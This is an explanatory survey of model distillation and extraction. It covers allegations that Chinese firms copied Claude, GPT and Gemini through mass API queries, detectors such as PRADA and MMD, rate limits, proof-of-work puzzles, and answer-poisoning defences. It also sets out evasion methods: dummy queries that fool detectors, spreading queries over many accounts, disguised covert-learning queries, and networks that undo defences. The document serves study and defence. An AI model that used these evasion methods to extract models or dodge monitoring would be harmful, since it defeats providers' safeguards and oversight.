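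According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding and in using other software. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out reasoning that might have led to finished answers. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment details and other records, and says it traced some to individual researchers. While Anthropic was still watching MiniMax's campaign, it released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model.

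Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also competes with these companies, and in the same article it defends the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. It does give specific numbers. The accusation against DeepSeek is the most famous, but it involves only 150,000 exchanges, which is less than 1% of the total and less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Still, s1 learned from 1,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could be valuable.

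Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, reports that Google described one attack with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, repeated the charge in a White House memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios wrote that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that they do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, and warned that their makers can deliberately remove safeguards.

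The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The three US security agencies say six companies, which the advisory names, extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

| Company | Period | Some of the models the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
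| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude models, Gemini 3 Pro |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models, GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They advise American companies to watch for suspicious traffic, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The advisory supports Anthropic's account of the three companies that both name, but it may not be independent evidence, because the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's data.

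### Do the dates fit?

The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its general model. It first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| American model | Public release | Next DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
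| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | updated V3 or R1, March or May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

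The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. They may be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

Later versions of V3 and R1 can explain most of the list, but not the advisory's dates, because DeepSeek could not have queried GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 through public services by mid-2025. The simplest explanation is that the agencies combined evidence from a longer period and gave the wrong end date. Similarly, the agencies accuse MiniMax of using Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. An update, M2.1, followed in December.

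The dates matter most for the advisory's claim about cost. DeepSeek said that training V3 cost $5.6 million. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), this figure convinced markets that a leading model could be cheap. The agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. For the original V3, that data could have come only from models available in 2024, which means at most three of the twelve on the list. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign began by late 2024, so their claim may still be true, but most of the models on the list came out too late to be relevant to it.

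Reinforcement learning could also explain R1's ability. DeepSeek reports that rewarding an early version for correct answers and proper formatting raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't rule out that V3 had already learned from other models' text.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use under a permissive licence, so distilling it would not by itself be misconduct.

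### How much distillation explains

Chinese researchers have described some of their distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, gives examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

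Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says such beliefs about distillation increasingly shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

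The experiments make the word "core" hard to defend for the models as a whole. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, thousands of times as much text as the "billions of tokens" that the agencies attribute to all six companies together. Copies also do well only when their base model is already strong, and a company still has to build that model or use someone else's. The claim is more plausible for the final stages of training, where a model learns to reason, write code and act as an agent. A few million good examples can matter a great deal at that point, and Anthropic says these are the skills the companies were trying to copy.

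Whether copying a model this way is legally theft is unsettled. According to the Reuters investigation, distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids it without permission, but breaking a contract is not the same as stealing intellectual property. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating "corporate law", whereas Anthropic's article mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. Opening accounts under false names may raise separate legal questions, regardless of how the customer uses the answers.

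American companies also build on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers whose products run on them. This borrowing is easier to defend because the Chinese companies published those models for others to use.

US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of such theft, but made no concrete commitments.

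## Detecting extraction in query traffic and raising its cost

A provider can rarely tell from a single query that someone is copying its model. A request to solve an equation looks the same whether it comes from a student or from a company collecting training data. But copying usually takes thousands or millions of queries, and the attacker chooses them for what they reveal, so together they may not resemble ordinary use. Detectors check for this difference. When a detector flags an account, the provider can block it, alter the answers it receives or make further queries more expensive.

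### Distances between one customer's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) described an early detector that later papers still use for comparison. It relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The researchers expected distances between an honest customer's queries to fit a similar curve, and distances between an attacker's computed queries to deviate from it.

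PRADA processes each customer's queries separately:

1. The model classifies the new query, for example as the digit 7.
2. The detector measures how far the query is from each stored query of the same class, and records the smallest distance.
3. It stores the new query only if this distance is large enough compared with those of the queries already stored, which saves memory.
4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average. It then calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
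5. If W is below a chosen threshold, it raises an alarm.

This test easily detects the 2017 attack by Papernot and colleagues. The attack makes new images by changing every pixel of an old one by the same amount, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A digit image has 784 pixels, so each new image is about √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 away from the old one, or slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white. Hundreds of such distances form a spike instead of the expected bell curve.

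The last three columns show how many queries each attack sent before the alarm:

| Victim model | Threshold for W | False alarms | Papernot's attack | Tramèr's attack | T-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 120 | 5,560 | 130 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 430 | 5,020 | missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 5,020 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after an attack switched to computed queries. Papernot's attack starts with 100 real digits or 430 real traffic signs, and Tramèr's with 5,000 random inputs. T-RND, one of the researchers' own attacks, takes larger steps, and against the traffic-sign model the distances between its queries happened to match those between real photos. A stricter threshold caught it. The 0.1% in the last row leaves out one kind of honest customer, a self-driving car that sends photo after photo of the same sign as it approaches. With the stricter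 threshold, these cars set off many false alarms.

PRADA does not work well against attacks that use only real photos, because the distances between those photos need not be unnatural. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA hardly reacted when a digit classifier was sent pictures of clothing, as in the *Knockoff Nets* attack. It also found PRADA unsuitable against two attacks that generate their images without any data.

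An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve of distances. Juuti and colleagues calculated that hiding 1,600 queries of Papernot's attack on the digit model would take 14,274 dummies. Across attacks, the number of dummies needed was three to ten times the original number of queries. These are minimum figures, because they only calculated which distances the dummies would need. When they tried to make such queries from random noise or altered photos, PRADA still detected the attack.

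### Comparing a whole window of text queries

PRADA fails on language-model traffic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA in its original form to text, and it raised an alarm for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers. Their own detector ignores query order and compares a window of 1,500 queries with a sample of past honest traffic.

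An embedding model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

The similarity of two queries is 1 if their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. Suppose it averages 0.50 within the honest sample. If the traffic in the window is honest too, similarity within the window and between the window and the sample will also average about 0.50, and MMD² will be close to 0. If the window contains medical questions built from a template, similarity might average 0.70 within the window and 0.40 between the window and the honest sample, which gives an MMD² of 0.70 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.40.

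Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing pairs of honest samples 1,000 times and taking the 95th percentile of the results. This requires no examples of attacks. The detector flagged far fewer honest windows than the expected 5%, probably because it averages each new window's score over 20 honest samples, which evens out chance differences.

They tested it on 14 pairs of attack traffic and honest traffic. The attack queries came from four published methods and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text taken from Wikipedia. Most of the honest queries came from standard datasets such as film reviews and news articles, and for the medical attack from real chatbot conversations about medicine. The researchers also adapted older detectors to the same embeddings and windows. The figures are percentages of windows flagged:

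| Detector | Honest traffic | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | 25% attack queries | Only attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

Under the formula, the expected MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of attack queries in a window, which is why diluted attacks are so hard to find. At a 10% share, it is a hundredth of its value for pure attack traffic, and at 5% it is a four-hundredth. Larger windows help because they reduce the random variation that hides a weak signal. In a test on five of the pairs, the detector caught 1.2% of windows with 5% attack queries when the windows held 100 queries, and 74.4% when they held 1,500.

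An attacker can also choose less conspicuous queries. In a test with film reviews, this lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% when the attacker's queries made up 5% of the traffic, but at 10% or more the detector still caught every attack. Choosing such queries also reduced the copy's agreement with the victim model from 78.3% to 70.1%. Liu and colleagues note that a stronger attacker could choose queries from a larger pool or paraphrase them.

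A bigger danger is that the stored "honest" traffic already contains an attack, which the detector then treats as normal. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference sample, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows with the same 5% share of attack queries. A provider that installs such a detector after months of undetected copying could easily have this problem.

The detector's false-alarm rate would probably be higher in practice than the 0.3% measured in these tests. In each test, the honest windows came from the same dataset as the reference sample, whereas real customers differ from one another. A law firm's queries, for example, would look unusual next to general chat. Most of the attack queries also came from different sources than the honest ones, so the detector may partly be responding to a change of subject.

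### How many honest customers a detector flags

Even a small error rate affects many people when almost everyone is honest. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts and 100 of them are copying its model. A detector catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the honest accounts:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Copying | 100 | 100 |

About 99 of every 100 flagged customers are innocent. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector would flag about 3,000 honest accounts, or 30 for each attacker. An alarm therefore justifies only further investigation, not automatic blocking.

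Repeated testing makes this worse. If a provider tests every account once a week and the errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate flags 41% of honest customers at least once a year. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably trigger alarms repeatedly, so fewer customers would be flagged, but each of them more often. The rate also depends on how many queries one test covers. Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per block of 50 queries, so their 0.1% could mean that about 11% of honest customers trigger an alarm within 6,000 queries.

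### Attacks spread over many accounts

PRADA starts testing a customer only after it has recorded more than 100 distances, so an attacker who divides 1,600 queries equally among sixteen accounts is never tested. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts can evade their method. Larger windows have the same weakness. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which is less than half of a 1,500-query window.

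The provider can instead test the traffic of many accounts together, but then honest users' queries dilute the attack. If attack queries make up 1% of all traffic, the expected MMD² is a ten-thousandth of its value for attack queries alone. The provider can use payment details and network addresses to work out which accounts belong together. In a group where half the queries belong to the attack, the expected MMD² is a quarter of that value, which is 2,500 times as high as when all traffic is tested together.

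In their September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching accounts and networks as well as prompts. They list three warning signs:

- usage that is out of proportion to the subscription
- new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed
- traffic on the scale of a large company

All three can have innocent explanations. A start-up that moves its product to a new account might also use its full allowance from the first day.

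The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare what they see. Aggregators resell access to several companies' models and automatically hide details about the original user. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several such routes so that no single provider sees the whole campaign, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Blocking accounts one at a time does little against such a system, which is the best argument for sharing information. But if companies share information, a false alarm at one could lock an honest customer out of several.

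#### Rate limits

Limiting the number of queries per account requires no detector and stops the least efficient attacks. At 1,000 queries a day, a standard data-free attack, which uses 20 million queries, would take 55 years. But Raj and Varma's 5,000 queries would take five days, and an attacker with 24,000 accounts could send all 20 million in less than a day. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists "systematic quota and cost optimization" among the tactics in the advisory, so the accused companies already plan around such limits.

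How low would a limit have to be? A theorem in *OML* (2024), a proposal for letting owners keep control of models that they distribute, gives an upper bound on the number N of answers an attacker may receive:

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the copy's error, δ is the probability that the attacker fails to get that close, and c is a constant. The bound is lower if the owner also wants to prevent rough copies. Ruling out copies with a 10% error allows a quarter as many answers as ruling out copies with a 5% error. The formula cannot give an actual limit for a large network, because nobody knows suitable values of c and d. Staying below the bound also does not guarantee safety, because the theorem assumes randomly drawn queries and an attacker may choose better ones.

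### Queries that no efficient detector can recognise

Better statistics cannot solve the detection problem in every case, as Ari Karchmer proved in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops clients from extracting the model.

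Some functions are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from carefully chosen ones. A detector that forces every client to send queries that look random would still not protect these functions, because Karchmer's attack uses queries that look random but secretly contain the chosen ones.

The method comes from Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*. Take a model whose input is four bits and whose answer is 1 if exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. The attacker doesn't know which positions matter and would like to ask about 1000, but a series of queries with a single 1 would look suspicious. The attacker first sends two random inputs, 0110 and 1101, then adds both to 1000 bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. This gives 0011. Finally, the attacker flips a randomly chosen bit, here the last, and sends the result:

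| Query | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First random input | 0110 | 1 |
| Second random input | 1101 | 1 |
| Disguised query | 0010 | 1 |

Adding the three answers in the same way gives 1, which is the model's answer for 1000, so the first position matters. If the random flip had hit the first or third bit, the result would have been wrong, so the attacker has to allow for some errors. With four bits, an observer could find the hidden query by trying every combination, but with hundreds of bits the observer would have to solve a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN).

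In LPN, the task is to find a secret set of positions in a bit string. The solver receives many random strings and is told, for each, whether an odd number of the secret positions contain a 1, but some of these answers are wrong. Without the errors, the solver could find the positions by solving linear equations, but nobody knows a fast method that works with them. Some encryption schemes depend on cryptographers' assumption that none exists. Karchmer uses a stronger form of this assumption, which also rules out certain algorithms much slower than polynomial-time ones.

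If this assumption is true, no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound for all models computable by polynomial-size decision trees. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the owner uses or adapt the attack to it.

The theorem leaves many kinds of detection possible. It covers decision trees, not deep networks or language models. The disguised queries resemble random strings of bits, so they would stand out among photos or sentences. Karchmer extended the technique to some less uniform inputs, but only for functions that depend on very few of the bits. The theorem also applies only to detection based on the queries themselves, so a provider can still catch the attacker through payment records. The attacker also has to pay for every query, including the disguised ones.

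Many attackers don't need to disguise their queries. If a model is easy to learn from ordinary examples, an attacker with suitable data can send the same kind of queries as everyone else. Raising the price of suspicious queries doesn't help much against this attacker either.

### Making suspicious users compute more

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed that users solve a puzzle before they receive each batch of answers. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending that makes a hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure) turn the full string into a binary number starting with k zeros. The only known method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with one calculation.

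The difficulty depends on how much the user's queries have revealed so far. To estimate this, the owner trains 50 to 250 extra models on parts of the training data and lets them vote on every query. If nearly all agree, the answer reveals little. If they are divided, it reveals more about the data behind it. The method measures the division by asking how likely it is that random noise would change the winner:

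probability = ½ · [sum over the losing classes of erfc((winner's votes − loser's votes) / 2σ)]

where σ is the size of the noise and erfc is a standard function that shrinks rapidly as the lead grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 50 models and σ = 2, a vote of 48 to 2 gives practically zero, and a vote of 27 to 23 gives about 8%. The server adds up each user's costs and compares the total with that of a typical honest user who has sent as many queries. The puzzle time grows exponentially with the difference.

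These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| User | Queries | Time before | Time with puzzles | Slowdown | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 1.2× | |
| Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 174× | 87.8% |
| Copycat CNN | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 174× | 78.1% |
| Data-free extraction | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9× | 87.2% |
| MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 1.2× | 91.7% |

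Across three datasets, honest users waited 3% to 23% longer, well below the doubling the researchers were willing to accept. *Knockoff Nets* took 40 to 289 times as long. The paper's text gives a slowdown of up to 100 times for data-free attacks, but its measurements show only 5 to 19 times.

MixMatch, the training method behind Jagielski and colleagues' 250-query copy, produced the most accurate copy in the table and was slowed no more than the honest user. Its queries were photos of the same kind as the victim's training data, which is also how Dziedzic and colleagues defined honest use. The puzzles therefore delay anyone who sends unfamiliar inputs, whatever their intentions, so an honest customer with unusual photos would wait as long as a thief who sent similar ones.

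The delays are also less of an obstacle than the multiples suggest. For *Knockoff Nets*, 86,185 seconds is about one day of computing, and an attacker with several computers could split the work. Opening more accounts would also help, because the server adds up costs separately for each one. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the difficulty separately for each query instead, so that spreading queries across accounts would give no advantage, but they did not test this version.

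## Changing the model or its answers to spoil the copy

A provider that can't tell which customers are copying its model can still make its answers less useful for training. It sends an altered answer y′ instead of the original answer y. The altered answer should worsen a copy trained on it but still serve a customer who only wants to read it.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, write this as an optimisation problem. For a classifier with K classes, the owner wants to maximise the error of a copy trained on y′, measured against y, subject to three conditions:

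- |y′₁ − y₁| + … + |y′_K − y_K| ≤ ε
- y′ has the same top class as y
- the probabilities in y′ are not negative and add up to 1

The budget ε limits how far the owner may distort an answer. It ranges from 0, which allows no change, to 2, which lets the owner move all the probability to other classes. Some defences drop the condition about the top class and accept that some customers will get a wrong label.

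The owner can't solve the problem exactly, because the copy doesn't exist yet and the attacker decides how to train it. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical treatment of the same trade-off, therefore studies the best defence both when the owner knows the attacker's strategy and when the owner doesn't.

### Giving less

The simplest change is to return less information, either by rounding the probabilities or by giving only the predicted class, known as a hard label. Rounding does little to prevent copying, and hard labels mainly hinder attackers who query with unrelated photos. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested hard labels against their own *Knockoff Nets* attack with 50,000 queries. The copy's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 23.4 points on the 200 bird species.

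By the measure above, a hard label can be a large distortion. Changing (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (1, 0, 0) is a distortion of 1.2 out of a maximum of 2, and the customer can no longer tell an uncertain answer from a confident one.

Attackers can recover some of the missing detail by sending several slightly shifted or rotated versions of each photo. If the model labels seven of ten versions "cat" and three "dog", the attacker can use 0.7 and 0.3 as a rough soft label. In Tang and colleagues' test on birds, this raised the accuracy of a copy trained on hard labels from 49.1% to 53.3%. A copy trained on unaltered soft labels reached 71.3%.

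### Turning the copy's training in the wrong direction

Orekondy and colleagues' own defence, prediction poisoning, uses the fact that an attacker trains on the answers and an honest customer doesn't. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the true answer y.
2. Run the same input through a stand-in for the copy. For each class, calculate the direction in which training on that class alone would move the stand-in's weights.
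3. Pick the class whose direction makes the widest angle with the direction for the true answer. Call the hard label for this class y*.
4. Mix the two: y′ = (1 − α) · y + α · y*, with α as large as the budget ε allows.

A randomly initialised network that nobody had trained worked best as the stand-in.

The victim model labels the photo from earlier sections 0.90 cat, 0.08 dog and 0.02 fox. For simplicity, this example assumes that the stand-in's only adjustable numbers are its three logits and that it currently gives each class a probability of one third. Training moves the logits by the target minus the current answer, which is (+0.57, −0.25, −0.31) for the true answer. Training on "dog" would move them in a direction 117° away from this, and training on "fox" 123° away, so the defence mixes in "fox".

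| Answer sent | Cat | Dog | Fox | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0° |
| Budget ε = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 23° |
| Budget ε = 1 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 72° |

At any angle below 90°, the copy still moves partly in the right direction, so it learns, but more slowly. With a budget of 1, the wrong animal also gets the highest probability in the altered answer. A completely confident answer would keep its label under any budget below 1. Changing (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) moves all of the probability and takes a distance of 2, so a budget below 1 moves less than half. Wrong labels therefore go mostly to unclear inputs. This suits the owner, because unrelated photos tend to get less confident answers than the photos the model was built for.

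In the experiments, poisoning cut the accuracy of a *Knockoff Nets* copy from 99.1% to 69.8% on handwritten digits, while the victim model lost less than one point. On bird images, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim lost two points. Random noise with a similar effect on the copy lowered the victim's accuracy far more.

The defence changed the direction of training less than these results might suggest. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 1, it turned the direction by only 25° on average, even when using the copy's exact weights. The average exceeded 90° only at the maximum budget of 2.

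Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version that never changes the top class. It failed against an attacker who ignored the probabilities and trained on the top class alone, because those labels were all still correct. The version that can change the top class lowered this attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points.

### Misleading only on unfamiliar inputs

Poisoning alters every answer, including those to honest customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, alter only the answers to inputs that look unfamiliar to the model. They train a second network, f̂, to give the correct class as low a probability as possible, and mix its answer with that of the victim model f:

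y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x)

α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(m − τ)))

Here m is the highest probability in the victim's answer, τ is a threshold and ν is 1,000, which is large enough to make the formula almost an on-off switch. With τ = 0.70, an input gets a practically unaltered answer if the victim's top probability is 0.71 and practically pure misinformation if it is 0.69. To make the threshold more reliable, the owner also trains the victim model to give all classes similar probabilities on a collection of unrelated images.

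With 17 kinds of flower, this defence held the *Knockoff Nets* copy to 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning, when both defended models were about 91% accurate. The undefended model was 98.2% accurate, so honest users lost about seven points of accuracy. The paper's summary reports a loss of less than half a point for honest users and a drop of up to 40% in the copy's accuracy, but those figures are for a milder setting.

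The defence works only if attackers send unfamiliar inputs. It would do little against someone with photos similar to the model's training data, such as the attacker who copied a CIFAR-10 model with 250 queries. The assumption is also becoming less safe as owners train their models on more varied data, which leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar.

### Why random noise averages out

Random noise looks like an easier way to spoil answers, but an attacker can remove it by repeating each query. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of n independent answers has an error of about

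σ / √n

With noise of σ = 0.10, averaging the answers to a hundred repeated queries reduces the error to 0.01. Doing this for 60,000 photos would take six million queries and cost $6,000 to $12,000 at the usual prices. The owner can block the averaging by deriving the noise from the input, so that the same photo always gets the same answer.

However, the attacker may not need to repeat any queries. If the noise averages to zero, so does its effect on the training steps, and a copy trained on enough different photos learns roughly what it would have learned without the noise. This also matters for quantum neural networks, whose answers are noisy even without a defence.

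Tang and colleagues point out that if the noise has a consistent bias, averaging the answers gives the attacker the average altered answer, as if the defence had no randomness. Some bias is hard to avoid when probabilities are near zero, because the owner has to cut off any noise that would make them negative.

The owner can also add noise to the input. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, showed for linear and logistic regression that well-chosen input noise keeps an attacker from finding the true parameters even with unlimited queries. An example from logistic regression suggests why. Suppose that w·x + b is 3, so the true answer is 0.953. If the noise changes this sum to 5 or 1 with equal probability, the answers are 0.993 and 0.731, and their average is 0.862. An attacker who inverts this average gets 1.83 instead of 3, and more queries don't correct the error.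 Someone who knew exactly how the owner chose the noise might still be able to correct for it.

### Attackers who undo the changes

An attacker can also learn to reverse a defence. In an attack called D-DAE, the attacker trains several small models and applies the suspected defence to their answers to get pairs of altered and clean answers. The attacker then trains another network on these pairs to turn altered answers back into clean ones, and runs the victim's answers through it before training the copy. If the attacker doesn't know which defence the owner uses, a detector trained in advance can suggest one.

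Tang and colleagues tested D-DAE and other attacks against a range of defences. They also built an attack that comes closer to the theoretical optimum. The best possible guess at a clean answer is the average of all clean answers that the defence would have turned into the altered one, and their attack estimates this average with a large lookup table. To keep the table manageable, they filled it only with answers close to the true one, which a real attacker doesn't know. This attack's results therefore show a worst case for the defences, not what an ordinary thief could achieve.

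The table gives the copy's accuracy in per cent for the 200 bird species after 50,000 queries with ImageNet photos. The victim model's accuracy was 82.2%.

| Defence | No recovery | D-DAE | Lookup table | Largest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 0 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.3 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 1.00 |
| Hard labels | 49.1 | 48.9 | 33.8 | 1.99 |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9 | 60.9 | 71.2 | 1.00 |
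| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1 | 39.1 | 71.6 | 1.88 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1 | 23.1 | 67.7 | 1.00 |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0 | 45.5 | 55.6 | 1.00 |

D-DAE undid about half of the damage that prediction poisoning did to the copy, and the lookup table undid practically all of it. This test used the form of poisoning that keeps the top class. Against several other defences, D-DAE made the copy worse, so an attacker has to know when to use the answers uncorrected.

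ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S are Tang and colleagues' own defences. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains on the altered answers unprocessed, and moves probability from the most likely class to the least likely. With a budget of 0.5, it would change (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.65, 0.08, 0.27), almost the same as poisoning does. It has by far the lowest figure in the first column, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who keeps only the top class, which it never changes. That attacker gets 49.1%, and one who also averages over shifted photos should get 53.3%, as with plain hard labels.

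ModelGuard-S assumes an attacker who recovers the answers as well as anyone could. It gives many different true answers the same altered one, so that nobody can work out which was the original. For each top class, the owner keeps an ordered list of answers and handles every new answer y as follows:

1. If no answer on the list is within ε of y, add y to the end of the list.
2. Send the first answer on the list that is within ε of y.

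Suppose ε is 0.4 and the list for "cat" starts with (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). If the model's answer to a query is (0.72, 0.24, 0.04), it is 0.36 away from that entry, so the customer receives the listed answer. Later, the model produces (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) for another query, which is too far from the first entry and becomes the second. The second entry is slightly closer to the earlier answer, at 0.34, but if someone repeats the earlier query, the owner still sends the first entry. If the owner sent the closest entry instead, the reply would change, and an attacker would learn from the change that the true answer lies near the border between the two.

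The strongest attack on ModelGuard-S produced a copy with 55.6% accuracy, two percentage points more than the strongest attack on hard labels. But unlike hard labels, ModelGuard-S still gives customers some information about the model's confidence. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could use the altered answers to recognise inputs unlike the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ModelGuard-S scored at least 0.8 with budgets up to 0.75, while hard labels always scored 0.5. ModelGuard-S also added almost no delay, unlike poisoning and ModelGuard-W.

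On CIFAR-10, these defenses made little difference, because with only ten classes the top labels alone are nearly enough to train a good copy. The best copies ranged from 85.4% accuracy against ModelGuard-S to 87.9% against an undefended model.

### Models that are harder to learn from

Some defences leave the answers alone and change the model. Xiao and colleagues, whose MEBooster makes copies more exact, also proposed a defence called Stochastic Norm Enlargement. It relies on a theoretical result for simple networks, which says that recovering a network from examples becomes harder as its weight matrices grow in norm, a measure of their overall size. The owner adds a term to the training loss:

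loss = usual loss + φ / (‖W₁‖ + … + ‖W_z‖)

The extra term shrinks as the norms grow, so training favours larger weights. In each round the program picks only z layers at random, because enlarging the weights in every layer at once could make training fail.

These are the copies' fidelities without and with the defence, in per cent. It cost the victim models 1.5 and 1.8 points of accuracy.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
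|---|---|---|
| Data-free extraction | 58.6 → 16.1 | 91.4 → 79.5 |
| Data-free extraction with MEBooster | 94.3 → 29.5 | 99.0 → 88.1 |
| MAZE | 71.5 → 58.4 | 68.8 → 61.0 |
| ActiveThief | 78.1 → 65.9 | 83.5 → 83.4 |

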